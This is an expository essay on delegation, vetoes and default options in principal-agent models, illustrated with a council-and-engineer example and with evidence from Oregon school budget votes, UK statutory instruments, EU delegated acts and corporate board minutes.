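The agent might also pay for control. At $b = 0.4$, moving from the principal's guess to full delegation raises the principal's loss by 0.077 but lowers the agent's by 0.243. If both value the decision equally relative to money, a payment between these amounts leaves both better off, though a civil servant could hardly offer one to his minister. Foerster and Habermacher (2025) develop this idea in a working paper, *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets*, with multinational companies and their subsidiaries in mind. They find that payments make delegation more common when objectives differ considerably. An agent who can write the terms may even propose limits on himself in advance, because he then has to compensate the principal for less.

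### What if she misjudges the bias?

The analysis so far assumes that the principal knows $b$ exactly. Real councils do not know how cautious their engineer is, and the calculations for the ceiling show how much they would lose by misjudging this.

A council that believes the agent's bias is 0.1 will set a ceiling of 0.9. If the true bias is 0.4, the council's loss is 0.102, which is worse than guessing. If it instead sets a ceiling of 0.6 for an agent whose bias is only 0.1, its loss is 0.027, three times the loss under the right ceiling but still slightly less than under the best advice. *Delegation and Discretion* (Armstrong, 1995) analyses this trade-off between restraining an untrustworthy agent and hindering a trustworthy one.

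If the two biases are equally likely, the best single ceiling is

$$c = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{0.1^2+0.4^2}{2}} \approx 0.71.$$

This limit is tighter than the 0.75 that would be right for the average bias, because a large bias does disproportionate harm. The average loss is 0.047, compared with 0.042 if the council could learn the bias first. Full delegation would give an average loss of 0.085, slightly more than guessing. Rough knowledge of the bias is therefore enough to set a limit, but whether to delegate without a limit depends heavily on the possibility of a very biased agent.

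Not knowing the direction of the bias does even less harm in this model. Suppose the agent wants either 0.25 too much or 0.25 too little. The council can impose a floor of 0.25 and a ceiling of 0.75. Only the ceiling constrains an agent who wants more, and only the floor constrains one who wants less, so the council's loss is 0.042 in both cases, the same as if it had known the direction.

Aybas and Callander review models in which the principal is unsure of the size or direction of the expert's bias. This uncertainty gives the expert somewhat more power as an adviser, but his advice still comes in coarse categories and wastes information.

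### When one recommendation does not reveal the rest

Delegation in this model depends on the council's promise not to overrule the engineer, which is hard to keep. Once he has chosen $3 million, the council can subtract his known bias, work out that the river needs $2 million, and want to spend that instead. If he expects to be overruled, he will not choose $3 million in the first place, and the council is back to relying on his vague advice.

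The subtraction works only because the expert's whole expertise consists of one number. Callander (2008), in *A Theory of Policy Expertise*, calls such expertise *invertible*, meaning that a single recommendation can turn a layperson into an expert. Real expertise is rarely like that. A patient who learns which operation her surgeon prefers cannot work out from this which operation would suit her best. In Callander's model, a recommendation reveals only part of what the expert knows. A legislature that has promised to let a bureaucracy decide then has less reason to break its promise, because it does not know what to do instead. The theory predicts that legislatures can delegate only issues that are complex enough, which Callander considers consistent with anecdotal evidence.

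Aybas and Callander work out the mechanism in a later model. In the water plant example, their model can be drawn as a graph with the size of the change to the old plant on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. The council's ideal outcome is 0 and the engineer's is $b$. The graph is a jagged line that slopes downwards on average, which they model as a *Brownian motion*, a continuous random walk. The engineer sees the whole line, while the council knows only where it starts, how steeply it falls on average and how much it wobbles.

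The engineer recommends the smallest change that produces his ideal outcome. The council can infer that all smaller changes are worse, since he would otherwise have recommended one. A larger change would bring the outcome closer to 0 on average, but it might go badly wrong.

Suppose that the old plant's outcome is 5, and each further unit of change lowers the outcome by 1 on average and adds 2 to its variance. If $b$ is 0.5, accepting the recommendation costs the council 0.25. Going further by $x$ would cost on average

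$$(0.5-x)^2 + 2x = 0.25 + x + x^2,$$

so any step beyond the recommendation makes things worse, and the council accepts it. Without the engineer, its best choice would be a change of 4 units, with an average loss of 9.

The council knows that the engineer has chosen his own favourite and that a better plan almost certainly exists, but it doesn't know which plan that is. After thinking about it, the council accepts his choice because it has no better option, though this might look like rubber-stamping from the outside. The engineer therefore gets exactly the result he would have chosen with full authority, even though the council has made no promise and may do anything it likes.

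If $b$ is 1.5, the same calculation gives $2.25 - x + x^2$, which is lowest at $x = 0.5$. The council would now use the recommendation as a starting point and go half a unit further. The engineer would expect this and shade his recommendation, and exact advice would break down again. In general, the council accepts if

$$b \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2|\mu|},$$

where $\mu$ is the average slope and $\sigma^2$ is the variance added by each unit of change. The right-hand side measures how complex the problem is. Greater complexity allows a more biased expert to get his way.

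A limited range of possible changes strengthens the expert's position further. There may then be no available change that reaches his ideal outcome, so he recommends the one that comes closest, which is also the best one for the council. Since the council cannot tell whether this is so, it has more reason to leave the recommendation alone. If the range is small enough, even an expert with a bias of 1.5 gets his way. The exception is an expert whose ideal outcome is no better for the council than the old plant.

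Aybas and Callander distinguish an expert's influence (how much his information shapes the decision) from his power (how far the outcome favours him). The expert in Crawford and Sobel's model has influence without power. In the complex case he can have both. This result holds in the equilibrium that is best for the expert and, if the range is unlimited, it also requires a principal who dislikes risk. Neither condition seems far-fetched for a council choosing between a plan its engineer will vouch for and one nobody has examined.

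### Advisers who know less

The models above also assume that the agent knows his subject perfectly. Suppose instead that the agent in the first model learns the single unknown number with probability $q$ and otherwise learns nothing, and that the principal cannot tell which has happened. If she delegates fully, an uninformed agent chooses 0.5 plus his bias, and her average loss becomes $b^2 + (1-q)/12$. This beats deciding alone only if $q$ is greater than $12b^2$. An agent with a bias of 0.1 needs to be informed more than 12% of the time, and one with a bias of 0.25 more than 75%. A principal who is unsure of her agent's competence can therefore delegate fairly safely only if their aims are close.

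The agent's imperfect knowledge can also reverse Dessein's ranking, a finding that Foerster and Habermacher credit to Ivanov (2010) and Argenziano and colleagues (2016). Suppose the bias is 0.2 and the agent knows only whether the state is above or below 0.5. The principal chooses 0.25 if he says "below" and 0.75 if he says "above". He tells the truth, because when the state is below 0.5 he wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75. Her loss is 0.021, compared with 0.061 if he made the decision himself.

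She would also lose more with a perfectly informed agent, whether she took his advice (0.061), let him decide (0.040) or set the best ceiling (0.029). The less informed agent has no finer knowledge to distort in his own favour, so she learns everything he knows without distortion.

Experts also choose what to find out. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert who will make the decision himself learns only which action is best for him. If he can only advise, the principal will discount this information, so in some problems the expert has reason to learn things that are equally useful to both of them. The principal then does better by taking advice than by delegating.

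*Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa 2024) studies advisers who can prove what they know but may keep quiet. The adviser is a conservative official who wants policy to respond less to new facts than the leader does. He receives a reward for reporting, but knows the leader will act on the report. The more competent the leader thinks the adviser is, the further she will move policy, and the more he stands to lose by reporting.

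Suppose that without advice the leader's average loss is 1, the official wants policy to move only a quarter as far as the facts warrant, and the reward is worth 0.25 to him. An official with perfect information then reports 52% of the time and reduces the leader's loss by about 8%. If his information is so noisy that the leader moves policy only a quarter as far as his evidence suggests, he reports 84% of the time and reduces her loss by about 11%, so she is better off with the worse-informed official. In the main model both sides know how competent he is, but Denisenko and colleagues report that leaders can still prefer limited competence under other assumptions about who knows what.

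Compulsory disclosure helps the leader if the official already has the information, and it helps her more when he is competent. But if he still has to gather the information, a competent official has good reason not to look when he expects to be forced to share what he finds. In that case, the leader does better to require disclosure only from relatively incompetent officials.

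## What a veto adds, and why the default matters

A council that cannot set a ceiling for its engineer can still veto a proposal. The value of the veto depends largely on what happens after a proposal is rejected, which is easiest to see when the council is fully informed.

### Take it or leave it

Suppose both sides know all the facts and the possible decisions lie along a line. The principal's ideal is 0, the agent's is +5, and each wants a decision as close to their own ideal as possible. Only the agent may propose a decision, he may do so once, and the principal can accept or refuse. If the default after a refusal is −3, she will accept anything from −3 to +3, so he proposes +3 and gets it. If the default is −1, he gets only +1. He gets his ideal of +5 if the default is −5 or lower, and he can't move the decision at all if the default is 0.

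*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) uses this reasoning to explain public spending. Its agent, the *agenda setter*, is an official such as a school superintendent who wants the largest budget that voters will pass. Voters choose between the budget he proposes and a fallback fixed by law, and nobody else can put a figure on the ballot. As long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the approved budget and often raises it.

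One of their examples resembles the water plant example. A highway department wants to replace a bridge and must tear down the old one to build the new one. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition, as long as replacing it is worthwhile. But the worse the old bridge is, the larger the new bridge the department can persuade voters to approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they pass a plan that every one of them considers too expensive.

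When Romer and Rosenthal wrote, Congress was considering bills to review federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years. They argued that the threat of a zero budget might strengthen agencies whose programmes legislators could not bear to lose. Most voters may even be better off if an official can raise some tax without their approval, because he can then no longer threaten them with having no service at all.

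These results are for a single vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) let the setter make a series of proposals, each compared with whatever the previous votes left in place. If there are enough possible policies, as when a legislature divides money among districts, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default was, even though the voters look ahead. This requires several voters, because it relies on different majorities approving successive proposals. A single principal can keep the original default by refusing every proposal, so if she knows what she is voting on, no series of proposals can leave her worse off than that default.

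### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts provided a test. They needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit, which Romer and Rosenthal give in slightly simplified form as

$$\text{fallback} = \text{base} \times 1.06^{\,\text{year} - 1916}.$$

The base depended on the district's spending in 1916. By 1971 the formula had multiplied the 1916 base by about 25, but a district that started with almost no base still had a fallback close to zero. Officials could not change the fallback, and it did not depend on current spending.

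Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They controlled for income, the cost to a household of extra spending, and the number of pupils per family. The clearest effect appeared at a fallback of about $211 per pupil, which they interpret as the least a district needed to keep its schools open. Districts with fallbacks just below this threshold proposed budgets about 14% higher than those just above it, though the standard error implies a range of about 4% to 25%. Schools in some districts did close for several months after voters rejected the budget.

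Other results fit the simple model less well. Above the threshold, a 10% higher fallback was associated with proposals about 1.8% higher, whereas the model predicts lower proposals when the fallback is below what voters want. A version with uncertain turnout allows either direction, but it also makes weaker predictions.

Districts could also vote several times a year, and the theory implied that officials would start high and come down. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 put the same budget on the ballot again, three raised it, and only ten cut it by more than 2%. All 42 passed a budget by the fourth vote. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more supporters turned out for later votes and that some opponents may have changed their minds as closure came nearer.

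Rosenthal himself later wrote, in *The Setter Model* (2012), that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Its assumption that officials want to maximise budgets does not seem to hold everywhere. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) covers 544 New York school districts. The large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while the small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted.

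A change in Oregon's law gave better evidence because it altered the fallback within the same state. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least as many dollars as it had spent the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. Two of the three devised the original model, and other things may have changed in those years, but the result matches the model's prediction.

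A veto can also hold spending down. Feld and Matsusaka compared Swiss cantons from 1980 to 1998 and found that a mandatory referendum on spending above 2.5 million francs was associated with 19% lower spending per head. The default may explain some of the contrast with Oregon, because Swiss voters who reject a new road lose only that road, while Oregon's voters could lose their schools.

### Not knowing what refusal means

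Oregon's voters also seem to have misjudged their fallback. The state gave districts an average of $229 per pupil, but the budgets and votes fit a model in which voters acted as if this money did not exist. Filimon, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *Asymmetric information and agenda control*, had already reported that voters were unaware of the aid, and Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters overlooked about 97% of it. Officials could therefore add the aid to whatever local taxes voters approved, which raised proposed budgets by roughly 30%.

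The fallback also included the aid, so refusal would have been less harmful than voters thought. Counting the aid would have put nearly every district above the $211 threshold. Some voters may therefore have approved higher budgets to prevent closures that were unlikely to happen. This is an inference from spending and vote counts, and a survey of voters would have been more direct evidence.

More suspicious voters would do better. In *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990), only the setter knows what follows a refusal, and voters treat his proposal as evidence about it. *Two-sided uncertainty in the monopoly agenda setter model* (Banks, 1993) adds uncertainty about what voters want, and the setter then asks for less than he would if voters knew the default. This is probably because a setter who really fears a refusal will ask for less to be safe, which makes a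 modest request a more convincing sign that the default is bad.

Ignorance of the proposal itself can be more harmful. Suppose the default is −3 again, but the principal cannot see where the proposal lies. The agent no longer has any reason to stop at +3, so he proposes his own ideal. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that his ideal is +5 and a 60% chance that it is +1, the expected distance from her ideal is 2.6, compared with 3 for the default. She approves, and sometimes ends up with +5. If she thought +5 was more likely than +1, she would refuse everything, as with the harmful projects discussed earlier. Lupia (1992) makes similar assumptions in his work on ballot measures, where voters know more about the status quo than about the alternative and are unsure what the agenda setter wants.

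### The closed rule

Legislatures sometimes choose this position. Under an *open rule*, members may amend a bill drafted by a specialised committee, while under a *closed rule* they may only accept or reject it. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) explains why a majority might give up its right to amend, even though the committee knows more and wants something different.

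In the model from the previous section, again with a bias of $1 million, a council that can rewrite the engineer's plan is in effect taking advice, and its average loss is 0.031.

Now suppose the council can only approve the engineer's plan or spend nothing. In one equilibrium, the council builds nothing if the river needs less than $1 million. If the river needs between $1 million and $3 million, the engineer proposes $4 million and the council approves. If it needs more, he proposes his own ideal, which is $1 million more than the need, and the council approves that too.

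The council would approve $4 million but refuse $2 million, because engineers whose rivers need far less would also ask for $2 million. An engineer whose river needs only $300,000, for example, wants $1.3 million and would rather have $2 million than nothing. If the council approved these requests, it would spend $2 million on rivers that need half a million on average. The same engineer would not ask for $4 million, because it is so far above what he wants that he would rather have nothing.

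The council's average loss is

$$b^2 + 6b^3 = 0.016,$$

about half its loss under the open rule. In 70% of cases the proposal reveals the exact need. The engineer can afford to be exact because the council cannot use what it learns to trim his plan by $1 million.

He also has more reason to investigate under the closed rule. Suppose the council can see whether he has studied the river. Studying it reduces his loss from 0.093 to 0.041 under the open rule, and from 0.083 to 0.005 under the closed rule, a reduction about 50% larger. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* gives this incentive as one reason why a parent body, acting in its own interest, often restricts its right to amend.

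The closed rule's advantage disappears as the bias grows. As long as advice comes in two categories, the council's loss from relying on it is $b^2 + 1/48$, so the closed rule is better only if $6b^3$ is less than 1/48, which requires a bias below about $1.5 million. Chiba and Leong (2023), in *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games*, find that in the earlier literature, too, the closed rule beats the open rule only if the bias is small.

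The game also has other equilibria, some better for the council, because the rules do not determine what the council should infer from an unexpected proposal. Mylovanov acknowledges this difficulty with vetoes.

### Is the veto worth keeping?

A closed rule can be better than an open rule and still worse than having no veto. The council's loss is 0.010 if it lets the engineer decide and 0.016 if it has a veto under the closed rule. For example, when the river needs $1.5 million, the engineer spends $2.5 million if he is free to choose and $4 million if he needs approval.

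Dessein concludes that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. As Mylovanov restates the result for the present model, full delegation is better for a fixed default $d$ whenever

$$b \le \frac{1-d}{3}.$$

If refusal means spending nothing, $d$ is 0 and full delegation is better than a veto up to a bias of 0.33. Above that, the veto is better, provided that the principal is not too averse to risk. A council that could choose for itself would stop delegating at a lower bias, 0.29.

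Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, a veto is better than delegation for any feasible divergence in preferences if it deters the agent from carrying out low-quality projects and such projects are likely enough.

In this invented example, a veto saves a town money without being used. Preparing a plan takes effort that the engineer values at 1. He gains 5 if the town builds a good plan and 2 if it builds a worthless one, so without a veto he would prepare both kinds. Now the council hires a consultant who recognises a worthless plan 60% of the time, and it rejects the plans she identifies. The engineer's expected gain from a worthless plan falls to $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$, which is less than the value of his effort, so he stops preparing them and the council never has to use its veto. If one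 plan in five had been worthless and each cost $3 million, the veto saves $600,000 per plan on average.

Chiba and Leong give another case in which a veto helps. A city asks an outside adviser whether to build a bridge or a pool. The adviser's reputation improves if the project succeeds, but he pays none of the cost, so he always wants to build something. Suppose success is worth 1 to the city, his choice succeeds 80% of the time, and the cost is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. If he decides, the city loses 0.2 on average. If it vetoes the expensive projects, it gains 0.15 on average. To do this, the city needs to know only the cost and the adviser's usual success rate. Chiba and Leong show that full delegation is never the best arrangement when the adviser bears none of the cost.

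The models reach different conclusions because they assume different conflicts between the principal and the agent. Dessein's agent wants what the principal wants plus a fixed amount, so he never wastes $3 million on a river that needs nothing. There, the veto mostly gives him a reason to distort his proposals. In the other two models, the agent may want a project that is worse than doing nothing, and refusing it has an obvious benefit. A council deciding whether to keep its veto should therefore ask whether its engineer tends to build useful plants somewhat too large, or sometimes builds plants the town does not need.

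### Choosing the default

Dessein also treats the default as fixed in his ranking. With a bias of 0.1, delegation is better for every default up to $7 million, but a principal who can choose the default can set it higher. Mylovanov's main result is that, under certain conditions, a veto with the right default can reproduce any incentive-compatible outcome, meaning any pattern of decisions that some arrangement without payments could produce with a self-interested agent.

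The council can get the same result from a veto as from its best ceiling of $9 million if refusing a proposal means that the town spends exactly $9 million. If the river needs $2 million, the engineer proposes $3 million. The council works out the true need and would like to spend $2 million, but it can choose only between $3 million and $9 million, so it approves. It approves for every need up to $8 million, because the $9 million default is then at least as far from the need as the proposal is.

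If the river needs more than $8 million, the engineer would like more than $9 million. The council refuses any request above $9 million because it believes the need is about $9 million, so he proposes 9. As with the ceiling, the limit binds in states above $1-2b$, or 0.8. The worked example in Mylovanov's discussion paper puts this threshold at $1-b$, or 0.9, but an engineer facing a need of 0.85 already wants 0.95, which is above the limit. The formula later in the paper gives the correct value.

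The council's average loss is 0.0087, the same as with the ceiling, but the council doesn't have to promise to approve anything. The default is usually terrible for the council, so the engineer has all the bargaining power he needs. But he uses it only to add $1 million, and in return the council gets a plan based on exact knowledge of the river.

A more moderate default would not work as well. If refusal means spending $5 million, the equilibrium described for the closed rule has a gap between $5 million and $9 million, and the loss is 0.015. The best default also becomes more extreme as the agent becomes more trustworthy, rising from $6 million for a bias of $4 million to $9 million for a bias of $1 million.

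Mylovanov's general result requires the agent's preferences to be what he calls regular. Preferences are not regular if the agent wants more than the principal when little is needed and less than she does when much is needed. For example, suppose an engineer who likes medium-sized plants wants $0.25 + 0.5s$, where $s$ is the need, and the council wants to let him choose anything between 1/3 and 2/3. If the default is 2/3 and he proposes 0.6, the council infers that the need is 0.7, so it refuses and gets the default, which is closer to the need. If the default is 1/3, it refuses 0.4 for the same reason. No default reproduces this arrangement, but the council can do better by letting this engineer decide freely. That is the best it can do with him, and a default of 0.5 achieves it.

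The result also excludes arrangements that choose between decisions at random, and it requires the default to actually take effect after a veto. A council that had just voted no might not spend $9 million. If the engineer expects the council to reopen the question, the default he faces is whatever it would decide then.

This is why more freedom after a refusal can hurt the principal. Suppose the council may replace a rejected plan with either $9 million or $4 million. An engineer whose river needs $3.5 million proposes $4.5 million. The council works out the need, sees that $4 million is closer to it, and chooses that instead. It would do the same to every proposal between $4 million and $6 million. He therefore stops making honest proposals in that range, and the council can no longer work out the need from them. If the council may replace a rejected plan with anything it likes, it is back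 to taking advice in two categories.

Legislatures do write defaults into law, though usually less drastic ones. Mylovanov cites a homeland security appropriation for 2006 that gave $340 million to a system for tracking foreign visitors but withheld $160 million until two committees approved a spending plan. If they refused, the agency would have only the other $180 million. Britain's Parliament uses two procedures for rules made by ministers. Some rules need its explicit approval, while others become law unless it rejects them within 40 days, even if it was too busy to consider them.

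### The council votes no

The third premise of the argument for control was that refusing does not leave the principal worse off than approving. For the council, refusing means keeping the old plant and spending nothing. Suppose the councillors are chemists who know that a $2 million plan would be best. If the loss again depends only on distance from the best plan, spending nothing is as bad as spending $2 million too much, so the engineer could get up to $4 million approved. He wants only $3 million, so the council approves his plan even though it knows he is overspending.

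More generally, let $D$ be the amount of wasted money that would hurt the town as much as keeping the old plant instead of building the best new one. The engineer can overspend by $D$ or by his bias, whichever is smaller. The premise is strictly true only if $D$ is zero, which would mean that the town does not need a new plant. But a better fallback limits the overspending. If repairs to the old pumps and a contract for emergency water treatment reduce $D$ to $400,000, a fully informed council need not approve more than $2.4 million. The effect of these measures on the engineer's plan alone is worth up to $600,000 to the council, even if the council never has to rely on them.

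The real council does not know $D$. It learns about the old plant mainly from the engineer, who also maintains it, whereas the officials in Romer and Rosenthal's model could not change the fallback. An outside inspection would help. It would be simpler than judging the new design, because the inspector only has to determine whether the old plant can run safely for another two years. The council should order the inspection and any repairs before it asks for a plan, while the engineer has no proposal to defend yet.

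The town could also refuse and ask for a cheaper plan. The default is then a delay followed by whatever he proposes next. He has a reason to lower the price only if he believes the town can wait. Otherwise he can submit the same plan again, as many Oregon superintendents did with their budgets.

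## How much influence superior knowledge buys in practice

In the models, an expert can have anything from no say to complete control, depending on the agent's bias, the default and what the principal can check. To find out where real agents fall in that range, researchers need to measure an agent's *influence*, which is the difference between what the principal decides and what she would have decided if she had known what he knows. If the council approves $3 million for a river but would have spent only $2 million if it had known what the engineer knows, his influence is $1 million. Aybas and Callander would call this power, because they use "influence" for any effect of the expert's information, including effects that help the principal.

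Raising the council's own guess of $1 million to $2 million only corrects its ignorance, so it does not count as influence. An outside observer sees only the $3 million. Nobody records what the council would have guessed without the engineer, and only he knows that $2 million was enough.

Even a well-documented decision can leave it unclear whether superior knowledge gave experts influence. Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2021), in *How bureaucrats shape political decisions*, retell a case from Graham Allison's history of the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy preferred a limited air strike on the Soviet missiles, but the Air Force told him that only a massive attack was possible, so he chose a blockade. Civilian experts later found that the limited strike had been feasible. The advice changed the decision, but whether it gave the Air Force influence depends on what its officers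 knew. If they believed what they told him, a president who knew everything they knew would also have chosen the blockade, and the advice changed the decision only because of an honest mistake. If they knew that a limited strike was feasible, they had a great deal of influence, even though they did not get an air strike.

Researchers usually measure something easier than the influence of superior knowledge. In *Bureaucratic Politics*, Brierley, Lowande and colleagues (2023) note that studies of whether politicians gain by appointing like-minded officials should use as their benchmark whether the official achieves what the politician prefers. By that standard the engineer does perfectly, since the council voted for $3 million and got it. Many other studies test whether the party in power affects policy, and they generally find that it does. But in *When Politics Matters*, Baekgaard, Blom-Hansen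 and Serritzlew (2015) found almost none that controlled for the influence of permanent officials.

### Anticipation or abdication

How often a principal uses her veto is the easiest number to find, but a low number has two opposite explanations. The agent may avoid proposals he expects her to refuse, in which case she is in control even though she rarely uses the veto. Or she may have stopped judging his proposals, and he can then propose what he likes.

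The number can be badly misleading, as the earlier example of the council's consultant shows. If nothing deters the engineer, 20 of every 100 plans he prepares are worthless. With the costs and gains assumed in that example, he stops preparing worthless plans once the consultant recognises at least half of them.

| Consultant recognises | Worthless plans submitted | Refused | Built |
|---|---|---|---|
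| 0% of worthless plans | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The council refuses nothing in both the best case and the worst. If refusals fall from eight to zero, either the consultant has become better at her job or she has stopped reading the plans. Approval rates for AI agents, which a later section covers, are ambiguous in the same way.

Barry Weingast and Mark Moran gave the best-known statement of the anticipation reading in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983). They studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that polices unfair business practices. Congress held few hearings about the agency and confirmed its commissioners with little fuss, so many observers concluded that Congress had lost control of it. Weingast and Moran argued that a committee with effective rewards and penalties would seldom need to use them, so Congress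 would look just as idle if its control were perfect.

They also argued that Congress turned on the FTC for overreaching at the end of the 1970s because opponents of the agency's policies had taken over the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. In their account, the agency had been under congressional control all along, pursuing policies that the senators previously overseeing it had encouraged. Their statistical evidence was that the kinds of cases the FTC brought varied with the political leanings of the subcommittee's members. This is a better test than counting vetoes, because an agent who anticipates refusal should change his proposals when the principal's wishes change, whereas one who faces no scrutiny has no need to.

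Timothy Muris, who had held senior posts at the FTC, disputed in 1986 that its record showed this degree of congressional control. Terry Moe objected more broadly in *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987). He argued that Weingast and Moran explained a good deal about what legislators want but very little about how they get it from an agency that knows more than they do and has its own aims. Presidents choose the FTC's chairmen, courts review its decisions, and its staff have their own views about which cases to bring. Any of these could have changed the agency's behavior at the same time as the subcommittee changed.

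Even with perfect data, researchers could not infer that a principal is in control just because an agent's proposals closely follow her wishes. The agent may still be taking everything he can get. In the take-it-or-leave-it example, a principal with an ideal of 0 and a default of −3 had to accept +3. If her ideal rose to 0.5, the agent would propose +4. A researcher would see his proposals respond strongly to her preferences and might conclude that she was in charge.

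### Parliament and statutory instruments

Ministers make most general law in Britain under powers granted by Acts of Parliament, usually in the form of *statutory instruments*. With very few exceptions, Parliament can reject an instrument but not amend it, so its power is strictly a veto. According to the Hansard Society's *Delegated Legislation*, Parliament rejected 16 instruments between 1950 and June 2022. The House of Commons rejected 11, the last in 1979, and the House of Lords rejected five. The Lords Constitution Committee's *The Legislative Process* (2018) compares the 16 rejections with a total of more than 169,000 instruments, a rate of about 0.01%.

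The number of rejections depends slightly on the definition. Blackwell, in *Delegated Legislation*, counted seven for the Lords in late 2015 because he included two votes to delay an instrument. The 169,000 is a bigger problem because it includes many instruments that Parliament has no procedure for scrutinising. According to the Constitution Committee, 3,000 to 3,500 instruments were made each year in the two decades or so before 2015, and about 1,200 of them came under scrutiny. If that proportion held for the whole period, Parliament rejected roughly one in 4,000 of the instruments it could have rejected, which is still very few but nearly three times the usual figure.

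Even this overstates how often members of Parliament had a chance to refuse. Most instruments become law unless one of the Houses votes against them within 40 days, and in the Commons the government largely decides whether there is time for a debate. Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, followed the more than 800 instruments that ministers had already signed into law in the 2019–21 session. Members tabled motions against 13 of them and debated eight, five of them after the 40 days had run out. It was unclear whether a vote against an instrument that late would have had any legal effect. For nearly all of these instruments, then, the low rejection rate reflects a failure of the first premise of the argument for control, because the principal never received a decision she could refuse.

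The Lords have more time, but as an unelected house they risk a constitutional quarrel whenever they defeat the government. The *Strathclyde Review* (2015) described a convention dating from 1968 that they should not reject instruments. Blackwell disputed that it still existed, and pointed out that Lord Strathclyde had once declared it dead. Whether or not the convention survives, peers who have judged an instrument and think it bad may still leave the veto unused to avoid such a quarrel.

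Blackwell thought there were signs that ministers anticipate refusal. He argued that the veto gives the Lords' committees leverage, and that its occasional use makes government departments more attentive. Ministers do withdraw instruments much more often than Parliament rejects them. At one point in the session that began in November 2023, the Hansard Society's *Statutory Instruments Dashboard* had recorded 459 instruments, of which ministers had withdrawn seven and resubmitted six. But departments also withdraw instruments to correct their own drafting errors, so these withdrawals cannot all be concessions to Parliament.

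Two episodes give more evidence about ministers' motives. In 2015 the Lords voted to delay a cut in tax credits, a benefit for people on low incomes, until the government had met certain conditions, and the government gave up the measure. In a 2024 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL]* (2024), Lord Thomas of Gresford looked at nine cases from the previous two sessions in which the Lords had passed a motion regretting an instrument. Such motions have no legal force, and all nine instruments became law unchanged. Ministers seem to give way to a refusal and ignore mere disapproval, which is roughly what the anticipation reading requires, though the tax credits vote is only one case and an unusually prominent one.

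The Constitution Committee leaned towards the other reading. It concluded that without amendments or a real risk of defeat, Parliament was doing "little more than rubber-stamping". The Hansard Society's *Licence to kill* adds that ministers who choose a statutory instrument over a full Act would expect little opposition. On this view, ministers correctly anticipate that Parliament will approve.

### Objections in the European Union

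The European Commission makes similar rules under powers that EU laws give it. *Delegated acts* supplement or amend the less essential parts of a law. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block them by objecting in time. *Implementing acts* set uniform conditions for applying a law, and the main check on them is a vote by a committee of member-state representatives.

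LSE's *A dearth of legislative vetoes* examines why Parliament and the Council have so seldom used their right to object, nearly a decade after they gained it. The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 strengthened the right, but vetoes did not become noticeably more common, and the two institutions hardly differ in how often they object. This similarity slightly weakens the idea that members of the European Parliament are simply too busy or too inexpert, because governments on the Council have ministries to advise them. It fits better with the Commission anticipating objections, though it would also fit a Commission that mostly wants what the other two institutions want.

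One exception shows how a principal without technical knowledge can come to refuse a proposal. The Commission had proposed a definition of nanomaterials for food labels, under which an ingredient would count as "nano" only if at least half of its particles were small enough. According to Parltrack, a website that follows the European Parliament's work, Parliament objected that the 50% threshold had no sound scientific basis. Parliament could rely on the EU's food safety authority, which had recommended a lower threshold, for example 10%, given the uncertainty about safety.

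The European Commission (2024) reports each year how often committees gave a positive opinion, a negative opinion or no opinion on draft implementing acts. The count doesn't distinguish a draft that the Commission rewrote during a meeting until enough governments were content from one that was approved unread, because both are recorded as positive opinions. The report also covers Parliament's use of its right of scrutiny, which is not a veto. Parliament can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, and the Commission must then reconsider the draft but may still adopt it. Parliament has repeatedly objected to the authorisation of genetically modified crops, and the Commission has authorised them anyway. Counting these objections together with vetoes would therefore overstate Parliament's power.

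### What board minutes record

A company's board of directors supervises the chief executive and has to approve some of his decisions. Board meetings are normally secret, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, obtained complete minutes from eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The minutes covered one year per company between 2007 and 2009 and recorded 1,037 decisions, along with 1,422 updates that required no decision.

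Boards voted against management in 0.9% of decisions and went along with it only partly in another 1.5%. In 99% of cases they had a single proposal in front of them and could only take it or leave it. (A figure of 3.3% for disagreement with the chief executive comes from the abstract of the 2011 working paper. In the paper itself, 3.3% is the share of decisions on which directors did not vote unanimously.)

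These rates miss most of the boards' activity, though they are as low as one would expect from directors who had stopped judging. The minutes also record what people said before they voted. Boards asked for more information on 8% of the issues and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or declined to vote with the chief executive.

Two of the companies had almost the same argument about the annual budget. Both boards thought the chief executive's proposal was far too high. One board told its chief executive to write a smaller budget. The other chief executive replied that interference in his budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and his board passed it unchanged. In a table of votes, the second case looks like agreement, but the directors had judged the budget too high and the chief executive had made it harder for them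 to refuse.

Another chief executive had to find a new strategic partner after his company was forced to stop working with an old one. He kept the board informed of his negotiations, chose a partner, and told the board afterwards. The board approved the legal papers two meetings later. This was one of the company's most important decisions that year, and the board never had a chance to veto it.

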